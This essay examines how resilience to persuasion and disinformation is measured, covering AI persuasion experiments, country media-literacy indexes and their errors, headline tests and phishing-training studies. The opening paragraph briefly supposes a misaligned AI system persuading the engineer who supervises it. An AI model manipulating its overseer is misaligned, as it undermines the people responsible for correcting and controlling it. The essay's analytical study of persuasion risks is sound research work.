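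Most studies of AI persuasion don't test whether a message would get people's attention because, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, they require participants to see it. Velez and colleagues think such studies therefore probably overstate the danger to democracies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Studies of people who are already listening may be more relevant to other dangers, such as a misaligned AI system trying to get something from the engineer supervising it, because the system would already have her attention.

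A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a failure of resilience, since some of the people who changed their minds after an open conversation may have heard a good argument for the first time. Others may resist for bad reasons. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) looked at transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive, and they would score well on a simple scale of resistance to persuasion.

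The result also depends on the persuader. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven AI models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The same population would therefore look more resilient in a test that used Grok than in one that used Claude. None of these experiments included a newspaper exposing the campaign or a rival party replying to it, so they could not measure how a society responds.

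Real-world evidence doesn't settle how resilient people are. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog post from November, argues that the strong results from experiments have not shown up outside them. That could mean that people are resilient, but it could also mean that few campaigns have seriously tried, that their messages reached hardly anyone, or that nobody noticed the successful ones.

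### Obstacles to a better measure

Researchers could avoid some of these problems with longer studies and more realistic conditions, but others are harder to fix. To calculate d′, someone has to decide which claims are true, and many political questions have no agreed answer. A fact-checker can't settle whether a neighborhood should allow taller buildings, for example. The accepted answer to a factual question can also change. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks and said they would not protect the general public from the coronavirus. In April the government recommended that people wear cloth face coverings. A test written in March with official advice as the answer key would have marked some correct answers wrong. If researchers use only settled facts, they leave out many of the claims that an attacker would choose.

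Serious attacks are also rare. Suppose attackers released forged recordings before ten national elections in a row and never disrupted one. The chance of disruption could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent per election, and with an election every four years, collecting this evidence would take about four decades. Attacks with synthetic DNA are rarer still, but investigators can place trial orders as often as they like.

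The equivalent for persuasion would be to deceive the public, which raises ethical problems. In one such experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI agents debate with users of a Reddit forum who did not know that they were talking to machines. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the agents' tactics. The forum's moderators objected, and the experiment, which ended early, became a scandal. Researchers can ask for consent, but people who know they are in a study of manipulation may be more careful than usual.

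Attackers adapt, so a test based on last year's forgeries goes out of date. They can also look for the people who are easiest to deceive. If 95 percent of a company's employees would never give a stranger their password, the company has a high average score, but an attacker who writes to every employee needs only one password.

Researchers also struggle to know what would have happened without a program. They can offer a course in some schools and not in others, but they can't randomly assign an independent press to countries. Neighboring countries also watch the same videos and use the same AI models, so comparing them doesn't isolate a program's effect. School trials can have a similar problem. If pupils who take a course correct their friends' mistakes, the friends also become harder to fool, and comparing the two groups understates the course's benefit. Researchers can reduce this problem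 by comparing whole towns, but they would need many towns and a lot of money.

Finally, people disagree about who should decide what counts as manipulation. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's novel *1984*. The department paused the board after three weeks and dissolved it in August. A government that treated its opponents' arguments as manipulation could report rising resilience whenever fewer people believed those arguments. Even an honest official measure might be dropped after a change of government if half the country saw it as a political weapon.

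### Unmeasurable or badly measured

Despite these obstacles, we can measure resilience to persuasion to some extent. Suppose a forged recording fools 30 percent of voters at one election and officials take three days to correct it. At the next election, a forgery of similar quality fools 15 percent and officials correct it in three hours. Luck might explain some of the difference, but we would still have some reason to think the country had become more resilient.

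We often use partial measures for things we can't observe as a whole. Engineers estimate whether a bridge would survive a major earthquake by testing its materials and simulating the shaking, although most bridges never face such an earthquake. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike an earthquake, a persuader can study its target to find weak points. But similar measurement problems come up elsewhere in AI safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that there is no agreed single scale for what AI systems can do, or for people's capacity to control them. Researchers still learn a good deal from testing particular abilities.

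There may be no single number for a country's resilience, because the ranking of two countries can depend on the attack. Suppose a forged recording would fool 20 percent of voters in country X and 40 percent in country Y. Country X would take two days to correct it, and country Y would take three hours. In both countries, the correction would convince three-quarters of the people who were fooled.

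| When the recording appears | Still fooled when they vote in X | Still fooled when they vote in Y |
|---|---|---|
| An hour before they vote | 20% | 40% |
| A day before they vote | 20% | 10% |
| A week before they vote | 5% | 10% |

Country X does better against the earliest and latest forgeries, and country Y does better against the one in between. More accurate measurement wouldn't change this. To give each country one score, someone would have to decide how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. Country indexes have the same problem when they combine many indicators into a single figure. DNA screening has it too, to a lesser degree, because IFP's 80 percent coverage target rests on assumed probabilities about how attackers behave.

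The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that current indicators have low construct validity, meaning they measure resilience poorly. They mostly record how individuals respond to one message over a short time, and some count every change of mind as a failure. Researchers can fix part of this by including true claims in their tests, following people for months, and testing election offices and newsrooms as well as voters.

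Better methods won't settle the dispute over what counts as manipulation, but some useful tests don't depend on settling it. Researchers could start with facts that people can usually agree on even when they disagree bitterly about immigration, such as where the polling stations are. The results might not carry over to the questions that divide people most.

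## Country indexes of resilience to disinformation

There is no agreed measure of resilience to persuasion, but several organizations publish country scores. Most of these scores concern disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose, so they leave out manipulation that uses only true statements. Esser, Solis and Chan (2026) reviewed ten such indexes in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*, written for the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body in Zurich. They found that most use proxies, such as social conditions or people's perceptions, instead of measuring disinformation directly. They recommend reading the scores as "comparative diagnostics", not as estimates of how much disinformation a country has.

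### Finland's score, step by step

To build an index, someone chooses the components, puts them on one scale, weights them and adds them up. *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (Open Society Institute – Sofia, 2026) ranks 41 European countries by their potential to withstand disinformation. It is a useful example because the institute, a Bulgarian think tank, publishes its data. The index uses eight figures that the institute considers predictors of media literacy, rather than testing people's media literacy directly.

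These figures come in very different units. In Finland, 68.4 percent of people say that most others can be trusted, and 15-year-olds average 490 points in reading on PISA, an international school test. To make such figures comparable, the institute works out how far each country is from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the countries differ. Its published scores fit this rule, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100:

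Score = 50 + 20 × (country's figure − average) / standard deviation

Trust averages about 32 percent across the 47 countries in the data, which include six outside Europe for comparison, and the standard deviation is about 19. Finland is almost two standard deviations above average, so it scores 89. The institute then multiplies each score by its weight.

| Component | Finland's figure | Score | Weight | Points |
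|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom (Freedom House) | 12, where 0 is best | 73 | 20% | 14.60 |
| Press freedom (Reporters Without Borders) | 87.18, where 100 is best | 73 | 20% | 14.60 |
| PISA reading | 490 | 64 | 30% | 19.20 |
| PISA science | 511 | 69 | 5% | 3.45 |
| PISA mathematics | 484 | 61 | 5% | 3.05 |
| Enrollment in higher education | 105% | 73 | 5% | 3.65 |
| Trust in other people | 68.4% | 89 | 10% | 8.90 |
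| Online political participation (UN) | 0.89, where 1 is best | 65 | 5% | 3.25 |
| Total | | | 100% | 70.70 |

(Enrollment can exceed 100 percent because the figure compares students of all ages with the number of people of the usual student age.)

Finland's total rounds to 71, as do the totals for Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands. Norway, Estonia, Sweden and Switzerland make up the rest of the leading group. Kosovo is last with 16 points, below North Macedonia and Albania with 19 each.

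Finland had ranked first since 2017 but is now officially second, behind Denmark. This change means very little, since adding up the published component scores puts Ireland first, followed by the Netherlands and Finland, and then Denmark. The component scores are rounded to whole numbers, which could shift each total by up to half a point, enough to explain why this order differs from the official one.

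### A mistake in the 2026 ranking

The Netherlands probably doesn't belong in the tie for first place. The index gives it a PISA reading score of 501, but the OECD, which runs PISA, reported its 2022 score as 459. Luxembourg did not take part that year, and the scores of five countries seem to have moved up one row as a result. Luxembourg has Malta's scores, Malta has Moldova's, Moldova has Montenegro's, Montenegro has the Netherlands', and the Netherlands has New Zealand's.

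The table shows what happens if four of these countries have their own PISA results restored and everything else stays the same. Luxembourg has no 2022 results to restore.

| Country | Published score, 2026 | Score with its own PISA results | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 71 | 65 | 64 |
| Montenegro | 44 | 33 | 32 |
| Malta | 40 | 47 | 45 |
| Moldova | 31 | 32 | 32 |

All four corrected scores are within two points of the 2023 scores. The two largest gains the institute reports, 12 points for Montenegro and 7 for the Netherlands, therefore come almost entirely from the mistake. The Netherlands would fall to about eighth place, where it was in 2023.

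Any large dataset can contain an error like this, but it is especially hard to notice in an index of resilience because nobody can observe Montenegro's resilience to check its score of 44. By contrast, if a DNA supplier reported a screening score that was much too high, trial orders could expose it.

### Conditions, opinions and policies

Other researchers have chosen quite different components, partly because they had different purposes. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) wanted to help researchers explain why disinformation spreads more easily in some democracies than in others. They chose seven conditions that make a country more vulnerable: a polarized society, populist politicians, low trust in the news, weak public broadcasters, audiences that share few news sources, a large advertising market and heavy use of social media. A large advertising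 market matters because people who invent stories for money can earn more in it.

The data covered 18 Western democracies and came from a large news survey, expert ratings, election results and figures on public television. Most of northern and western Europe, along with Canada, came out as highly resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more vulnerable group. The United States came out as the most vulnerable, in a group of its own.

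A 2024 index of epistemic vulnerability instead uses only self-reports. It combines survey answers from 20 Western democracies about how often people come across false news, how much they distrust the media and how hard they find it to tell fact from fiction. The index is meant to capture a general loss of confidence in political information, which can happen even where outright lies are rare. Its weakness is that someone who believed every false story would report seeing few of them and feel quite sure of the facts.

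*Standing Firm?* (Choo and Solis 2023) measures how well a country's media system withstands foreign influence. Choo and Solis built the index for USAID, which wanted to find weak points in 17 formerly communist countries outside the European Union. It covers 2010 to 2020 and uses 58 indicators of the state of audiences, journalists and public institutions.

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a list of things to measure but gave no scores. It argues that nobody can tell how a new technology has changed a country without knowing what the country was like before. Climate scientists have long records of temperature and water levels, but no equivalent records exist of how people get and share information. The list therefore includes only things that someone could measure repeatedly, for decades and in very different cultures, such as adults' reading skills, ownership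 of devices, internet outages and spending on advertising. A sudden rise in advertising before an election, for example, can be a sign of an influence operation. Much of the data is missing. The OECD has tested adults' ability to solve problems with digital tools in only a small number of countries, and few of those took part more than twice.

The Council of Europe's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* describes a method that deliberately avoids both rankings and a single score. The Council, a human rights organization, wants to help its member states find gaps in their policies. It collects three kinds of information and keeps them apart:

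- statistics on conditions in the country, such as school results and risks to press freedom
- a questionnaire in which the government states which laws, strategies and programs it has
- a similar questionnaire for civil society groups about what they see in practice

Suppose a government answers yes to four of five questions about training people to teach media literacy. That 80 percent earns the top mark of 5, which requires at least 75 percent. If only 20 percent of the civil society groups say they notice media literacy projects in poor or rural areas, that result earns a 2. Averaging the two marks to 3.5 would hide the most useful finding, that the government has a program many people may never encounter.

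The government's answers still describe outputs, such as a strategy, a budget or a coordinating body, which a country can have without anyone becoming harder to fool. Governments also assess themselves, and some of the groups that check them may hope for funding. The Council leaves security and election integrity out of the assessment, although it considers both very important.

### When the same figure means opposite things

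Some of the indicators in these indexes are poor measures of resilience. Humprecht and colleagues, for example, count trust in the news as a strength, which makes sense in a country with reliable news. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applies their framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, where governments had weakened democratic institutions to varying degrees. Of the four, Poland had the highest trust in the media, even though its governing party had taken over the state broadcaster and critics saw the channel as a source of party propaganda. Poles who trusted that channel were probably easier to mislead than those who didn't.

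The framework also treats it as a strength when many people follow the same news outlet, because a correction there reaches most of them. In Hungary, about 60 percent of people got news from RTL Klub, one of the few large broadcasters still independent of the government, so the high figure was probably a good sign. But the figure would have been just as high if those people had watched a government-controlled channel instead.

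Adding measures of civil society and political control over the media moved Hungary to the bottom of the European countries in the comparison and put it in a group with only Poland. On the original seven conditions alone, the two countries had looked much like their neighbors.

Laws are just as hard to score. Choo and Solis think Moldova's 2018 ban on rebroadcasting Russian news and political programs may have helped limit foreign influence. Belarus passed a law against foreign influence the same year, and its president used it mainly to pressure journalists at home. An index that gave a point for such a law would raise both countries' scores.

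The Media Literacy Index has similar problems. Forty percent of a country's score comes from tests taken by 15-year-olds, hardly any of whom can vote. Greece gets the full 100 points for enrollment in higher education and Luxembourg gets 0, probably because many Greek students stay registered for years after they should have graduated and many Luxembourgers study abroad. Enrollment counts for only 5 percent of the total score, so the effect is limited, but an average enrollment score would still raise Luxembourg's total by 2.5 points.

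Scores that compare each country with the average also can't show a change that affects every country equally. Suppose the institute added a real test of how easily people are fooled. If AI then made everyone in Europe easier to fool by the same amount, the average would fall along with each country's result, and no country's score would change.

### How much the indexes disagree

The indexes generally agree that the Nordic countries are resilient. They disagree sharply about some others.

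| Country | Media Literacy Index 2026 | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18th of 47, in the second of five groups | Most vulnerable of 18, according to Humprecht and colleagues |
| Georgia | 38th of 41, in the lowest group | Most resilient of 17, according to Choo and Solis |
| Portugal | 17th of 41, in the second group | In a vulnerable group with Greece, according to Humprecht and colleagues; in the same group as Finland in *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* |

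The indexes disagree about the United States mainly because they use different components. Most of the Media Literacy Index comes from teenagers' reading ability, which is high in the United States, and press freedom, on which the country did fairly well. Humprecht and colleagues leave out schools and count the country's polarization, distrust, weak public broadcasting and huge advertising market against it. Both assessments could be accurate about what they measure.

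Georgia's rank also depends on the comparison group and the period. Choo and Solis compared it with countries such as Belarus and Turkmenistan between 2010 and 2020, whereas the Media Literacy Index compares it with Denmark and relies heavily on reading scores, which are low in Georgia. But even among the nine countries in both indexes, Georgia ranks first in one and sixth in the other.

The country rankings in the 2024 index of epistemic vulnerability correlate at 0.92 with those of Humprecht and colleagues. This close agreement doesn't prove that the indexes are right, because both count distrust of the media as a weakness. If that is a mistake, it affects both rankings.

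In the Media Literacy Index, the weights matter less than the components. If all eight components counted equally, the same eight countries would lead, the same five would come last, and no country would move more than seven places. Turkey would gain the most, rising from 36th to 29th, because it gets 0 on both measures of press freedom, which would count for 25 percent of the total instead of 40. Rankings are stable when countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. This correlation makes the index harder to manipulate by adjusting the weights, but it also means the eight components contain less separate information than their number suggests.

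Even equal weights favor some indicators over others. Choo and Solis average the indicators within each part of their index and then average the three parts. The part on journalists and media companies has 10 indicators and the part on audiences has 25, so an indicator about journalists counts, on average, two and a half times as much as one about audiences.

### Old data in new indexes

A recent index can rely on old data. The Media Literacy Index 2026 uses the latest data available in June 2025, but a fifth of each country's total comes from Freedom House's press freedom scores, which were last published in 2017 and cover 2016.

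North Macedonia scores 7 on the old Freedom House measure and 48 on the recent one from Reporters Without Borders. The gap may reflect the organizations' different methods, but it may also reflect the country's change of government in 2017. If North Macedonia scored 48 on both measures, its total would rise from 19 to 27, and it would move from 40th place to 37th.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, which uses data up to about 2020, found Slovakia the most resilient of the four countries it compared. In 2024 the Slovak government closed the public broadcaster, which Slovaks had considered their most objective source of news, and replaced it with a new one.

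Interviews can pick up recent changes sooner, but their results depend more on who answers. For its 2024 disinformation resilience index, AMO, a Czech research institute, interviewed media experts, officials and the heads of nonprofits about how Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed public opinion, media ownership and the law in their countries.

Infrequent data may be good enough for conditions that change slowly, such as a country's reading ability, which doesn't change much in two years. But AI models can change a great deal in that time, and an index built mainly from school tests and surveys doesn't show these changes.

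### Scores and real influence campaigns

The most convincing evidence for an index would be scores, published before an influence campaign, that correctly predicted which countries would cope well with it. Nobody seems to have shown this for any index.

Humprecht and colleagues came closest, since they checked their framework against an outcome. Their seven conditions explained 83 percent of the differences between countries in how many people said they had seen completely made-up stories in the past week. However, they point out that people who believe a made-up story don't report it as made up. People who distrust the news may also call true stories invented, so the outcome may partly measure distrust in the news, which is also one of the seven conditions.

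The researchers also tried experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, and the share of differences explained fell to 40 percent. With only 18 countries, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 41 percent on average (7 divided by 17), so the second test provides little support unless the researchers already corrected for this.

The factors that protect people from disinformation may also vary by country. In a later study, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues surveyed people in six countries about their willingness to pass on disinformation. Extreme political views made people more willing in some countries, and low education did in others. Heavy use of social media, use of alternative media and support for populist parties did so across countries. An index that gives education the same weight everywhere will therefore fit some countries better than others.

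The institute in Sofia compares its scores with two sets of survey results. People in low-scoring countries tend to avoid the news more. In Bulgaria, 63 percent do so at least sometimes, compared with about 30 percent or less in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands. People in high-scoring countries tend to worry more about Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own security. Neither pattern shows how anyone responded to disinformation. A country's history also affects how its people see Russia. Georgia, which fought a war with Russia in 2008, has a low score but a high level of concern.

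Known disinformation campaigns don't give the indexes much support either. Humprecht and colleagues put Britain in their most resilient group but acknowledge that disinformation was a major problem in its 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They conclude that a resilient country can still be at risk when a debate becomes very polarized.

Romania and Moldova both scored 32 in the 2023 Media Literacy Index, and both held presidential elections late in 2024 amid reports of Russian interference. In Romania, a little-known candidate won the first round after a huge campaign on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. In Moldova, the pro-European president won a second term, and voters narrowly approved the goal of joining the European Union. A reader of the index would have had no reason to expect such different results. But the reported interference differed in size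 and method between the two countries, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the Romanian court's decision showed resilience or a failure of it.

A fair test of an index would need scores from before the campaigns, judges who didn't know the scores, and some allowance for how hard each country was attacked. Even then, the small number of countries would leave the result uncertain. If scores and results had a correlation of 0.5 across 18 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04, which would make the index nearly useless, to 0.78, which would make it very good.

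### Persuasion by AI in private

None of these indexes measures how people respond when an AI system argues with them one to one. The Media Literacy Index mentions generative AI as a reason disinformation is a growing problem, but none of its eight components concerns AI. The Council of Europe asks governments whether teachers learn about deepfakes and biased algorithms, and asks civil society groups whether media literacy projects cover AI. The Carnegie Endowment comes a little closer with its suggestion to count generative AI among the services available in a country and to record how companies collect and use customers' data. This would give some idea of how common the tools for targeted persuasion are.

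The conditions that protect a country from false news may protect it less well from a persuasive chatbot. Journalists can expose a forged video because they can see it, and if many people follow the same news program, most of them will hear the correction. A private conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing in public to correct, and the chatbot can give the next person a different argument. A free press would still help people who decided to check what they had heard, but someone convinced by the chatbot might see no need to check.

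Even direct measurement of disinformation would miss private conversations with chatbots. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* compares posts from accounts with low and high credibility. Relative to their number of followers, low-credibility accounts got more interactions per post on every platform except LinkedIn. This measures the problem much more directly than a reading test does, and the researchers can repeat it. But it doesn't cover private chats, and platforms had not responded to requests made in January 2026 for data on whether such accounts earn money. AI companies are likely to be at least as reluctant to share what their chatbots say to individual users.

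An index could add some figures that are fairly easy to collect, such as the share of adults who ask chatbots about politics and, of those, the share who use only one. It would also be more useful if it recorded whether independent researchers have tested popular models in the country's own languages. Otherwise, a government might rely on tests in English while most of its citizens talk to the models in Albanian or Georgian.

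### What a rough index can still show

Defenders of these indexes can reply that even an imperfect measure can show that Kosovo has weaker schools than Estonia, or that journalists are less free in Turkey than in Norway. Large differences like these remain when the weights change. They also matter for many reasons besides disinformation, so a government that responds by improving its schools will probably benefit even if the index measures resilience poorly. The institute says its index has limitations and offers it as a basis for debate and further research.

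This is a good defense of the components but a weaker one of the totals. Cyprus has a total score of 33 and Turkey 30, so they look almost equally vulnerable. But on the older press freedom measure, Cyprus scores 59 and Turkey 0, while in reading, Cyprus scores 15 and Turkey 49. A foundation might therefore support reading lessons in Cyprus and independent journalists in Turkey, a difference in needs it could see in the component scores but not in the ranking.

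A low score is only a reason to look more closely. Press freedom may be a country's weakest point, but if the government would block any project to improve it, the same money might do more good in schools. A funder could find out by studying a couple of countries in depth, as NORDIS's *How to assess national resilience to online misinformation* does for Finland and Lithuania, using 30 indicators and considering what is particular to each country. The funder would also need to estimate how much a given project would improve resilience, which a country's score doesn't show. A minister who wants a higher ranking might not wait for that estimate, because increasing university enrollment is quicker than making voters harder to deceive.

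## Direct tests of how people and institutions respond to manipulation

Researchers test how people respond to manipulation by asking them to judge false claims. Employers send their own staff fake scam emails, and election offices rehearse for a crisis. These tests record actual responses, whereas a country's reading scores and press laws can't show what its voters would do if they heard a forged recording. But the attacks tested are usually much milder than what a determined manipulator would attempt.

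### Twenty headlines

For years, researchers studying how easily people fall for false news made up their own sets of headlines, and some used only false ones. When two studies disagreed, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the people or the headlines. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) set out to build a standard test in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*.

The researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, write thousands of fake headlines, and took real ones from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 413 headlines. Experts cut the list to 100 in two rounds of review, and 409 Americans then sorted those into real and fake. For the final test, the researchers chose ten real and ten fake headlines of varying difficulty that best distinguished people who are good at spotting false news from people who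 aren't. One fake headline blames the Ebola virus on American nuclear weapons tests. One real headline says the hotel chain Hyatt will stop putting small bottles in its bathrooms.

Each correct answer earns a point, so someone who calls every headline fake gets 10 out of 20, the average for random guessing. The test therefore also gives separate scores for real headlines, fake headlines, distrust (calling too many headlines fake) and naivety (calling too many real). The median score was 14 in the United States and 13 in Britain.

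*Bad News* is a popular free online game that teaches players about six common manipulation techniques in about 15 minutes. Maertens and colleagues gave 421 American players an eight-headline version of the test before and after the game. After playing, they recognized an average of 0.28 more of the four fake headlines but 0.17 fewer of the four real ones. Their total score rose by only 0.11, which could easily be chance, and their distrust increased. A test with only fake headlines would have made the game look successful. But the players already scored well above the national average, so they had little room to improve, and the study had no control group. The game may also teach people to spot particular tricks that a general test doesn't cover.

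The test is better at comparing groups than at judging individuals. When 225 of the original participants took it again eight or nine months later, their two scores correlated at 0.58. Even if nobody's ability had changed, a correlation that low would mean a person's score typically moves two or three points between sittings.

Maertens and colleagues checked the test's validity by comparing it with other tests. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with a set of true and false claims about COVID-19 and at about 0.5 with a test of misleading social media posts, but at only 0.26 with another set of test items. All of these are questionnaires too, so a high score doesn't show that someone would hang up on a persuasive caller.

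The wording of a misinformation test seems to have little effect on its results. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* tested 2,622 Americans using five question wordings and three answer scales, and found consistent results. Partisanship and myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side, explained the scores better than analytical thinking did. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, therefore measure myside bias separately from discernment and from a general readiness to accept claims. Training in logic might do little for people who are misled mainly by party loyalty.

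### Repeating a test across a country

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov gave the 20-headline test to 1,516 American adults, who classified 65 percent of the headlines correctly, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*. Of those aged 65 or older, 36 percent got more than 16 right, compared with 11 percent of those under 30. The University of British Columbia reports that a later study of 24 countries also found the youngest adults to be among the most vulnerable. Each of these surveys covers only one period, so it can't show whether a country is getting better or worse.

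A yearly survey of about 1,000 people could detect a change of roughly 0.4 points in the national average score beyond sampling error. But the pollster would have to keep using the same survey company, because Maertens and colleagues found larger differences between survey platforms than between Britain and the United States. The headlines also go out of date, as with the one about Hyatt that gives 2021 as the deadline, and anyone can now look up the answers online. If the pollster replaced half of the headlines, the score might change only because the new ones were easier, so some people would have to take both versions. Even a perfect series of surveys would not show why the average had moved, or how well people would resist an AI system that argued with them for an hour.

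The closest thing to such a series is the *Reality Gap Index* from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard has YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about three false claims spreading online at the time. The surveys began in June 2025 as monthly and are now quarterly. NewsGuard reported that in the first one, 49 percent believed at least one claim and only 7 percent recognized all three as false. The 49 percent may be less alarming than it sounds, because the result would be the same if only a fifth of people believed each claim and believing one made nobody more likely to believe another (1 − 0.8³).

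The index reached 64 percent that summer. NewsGuard's review of the year, which appears in beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims Across Seven Months*, gives an average of 50 percent for the first six months and 46 percent for all seven, so the December figure must have been about 22 percent. Americans can't have become that much harder to fool in a few months. NewsGuard says the swings may have less to do with gullibility than with how appealing the claims were and how widely they spread. The survey also includes only false claims, so its results can't show whether people who reject them are discerning or just distrustful in general.

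### Five measures for a whole society

Headline tests leave out the newsrooms, platforms and election offices that people rely on. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes five measures of how well a community or institution keeps a shared picture of reality when anyone can produce convincing fakes. It defines the measures but doesn't specify units or data sources, so the table suggests some.

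| Measure | What it covers | Possible unit | Possible data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity coverage | Widely seen media whose origin people can verify | Share of views of the week's most-watched news videos | Platforms' view counts and checks of digital signatures |
| Correction latency | Time until a community agrees on whether something is real, and how far corrections reach | Minutes until half the people who saw a fake have seen a correction | Time-stamped posts and follow-up surveys |
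| Manipulation susceptibility | Change in belief or behavior during a controlled trial | Points on a 100-point scale, or share who do what the message asks | Experiments with volunteers |
| Verification load | Effort needed to establish what is authentic, including the burden on honest people | Staff hours per item | Work logs from newsrooms and election offices |
| Attribution stability | How reliably investigators can trace content as attackers adapt | Share of planted items traced to the right source each quarter | Exercises in which the organizers know the source |

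More media can carry digital signatures without anyone becoming better informed. A signature can show who published a video and whether anyone has altered it since, but a state broadcaster could sign all of its false reports.

A falling verification load is just as ambiguous. If a newsroom spends two hours checking each of 40 video clips one month and 15 minutes checking each of 40 clips the next, its load drops from 80 hours to 10. The newsroom may have bought better tools, or its reporters may now only glance at a clip before publishing it.

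The main difficulty with attribution stability is that investigators of a real campaign may never learn who was behind it. They might consistently agree on the wrong group because the attackers keep imitating it. Planted items have a known source, but they may be easier to trace than a skilled attacker's work.

Measuring manipulation susceptibility has the same weaknesses as the persuasion experiments. The results depend on which AI model does the persuading, and they don't distinguish people persuaded by a good argument from people fooled by a trick. The measure could also miss people starting to dismiss authentic evidence as fake, which Ferrara considers a serious danger. A trial would need to include some genuine recordings to detect this.

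### Timing one correction

One fake image shows how much the measured time to correction depends on the chosen start and end points. On the morning of May 22, 2023, Twitter accounts spread an image, probably made with AI, of black smoke near the Pentagon. One account had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg News. American stocks dipped as the image spread.

| Time | Event |
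|---|---|
| 10:06 a.m. | The Dow Jones stock index starts to fall |
| 10:10 a.m. | The index is down about 80 points |
| 10:13 a.m. | The index has recovered |
| 10:27 a.m. | The local fire department posts that there has been no explosion |

Measured from 10:06, the correction took seven minutes if it ended when the market recovered and 21 minutes if it ended with the fire department's denial. Both times would be longer if measured from the first copy of the image. Ferrara's measure also includes how many of the people who saw the image ever saw a correction, which neither time shows. If a survey a week later found that only 40 percent had, the correction would still be incomplete by the unit in the table, however quickly the fire department had responded.

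The Pentagon image was also easy to disprove, since anyone nearby could look. A harder case came on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The state's attorney general warned the public the next day. But the calls were private, like conversations with a chatbot, so the warning had to reach the same voters through the news. Timing only the corrections of public images would show little about how a country responds to calls like these.

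### Fake scam emails at work

Employers already test human resilience to manipulation on a large scale. Many send their staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Anyone who clicks the link sees advice on spotting such emails. A click is much easier to interpret than a change of political opinion, because the employer knows that the email was deceptive and that clicking was a mistake.

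One of the most careful studies is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed results for 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center in California. The center had randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups got different kinds of training page after a click, and the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message. The center used ten different emails and sent them to every group in the same set of varying orders, so a run of easy emails could not make the training look good.

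The training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples show. The last column is the average of the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
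| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

A security manager could report progress by sending the vacation email one year and the password email the next. The failure rate would drop by about 29 points, 17 times the effect of the training, even if employees were no more careful. Fewer than 10 percent of employees clicked in the first month, but 56 percent clicked at least once over the eight months, so a single test in the first month would have missed most of the employees who eventually clicked.

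An improvement of 1.7 points also does little to stop an attacker who can write to many people. If each of 20 employees has a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is 88 percent. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3 percent only reduces that to 82 percent.

The study gives a strong reason not to judge training by the number of people trained. Employees in the trained groups clicked 15,332 times, and each click produced a training session that could accurately be counted in a yearly report. But staff completed only 24 percent of those sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. The medical center also requires yearly security training, and in an average month 83.7 percent of employees were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken this course and whether they clicked. That comparison was not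 randomized, and it can't show how employees would do if they had never taken the course.

The results do not rule out a benefit from better training. Among employees who received an interactive exercise, those who had completed one were 19 percent less likely to fail later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because employees who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who left it unfinished.

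Other studies suggest that inattention is a bigger problem than lack of knowledge. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training of this kind works mainly by regularly reminding employees that phishing exists, since they seldom read the material. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger and colleagues in which mindfulness training protected people better than further training in rules for spotting phishing. If manipulation in general works partly because people aren't paying attention, a written test of media literacy could miss much of what protects them.

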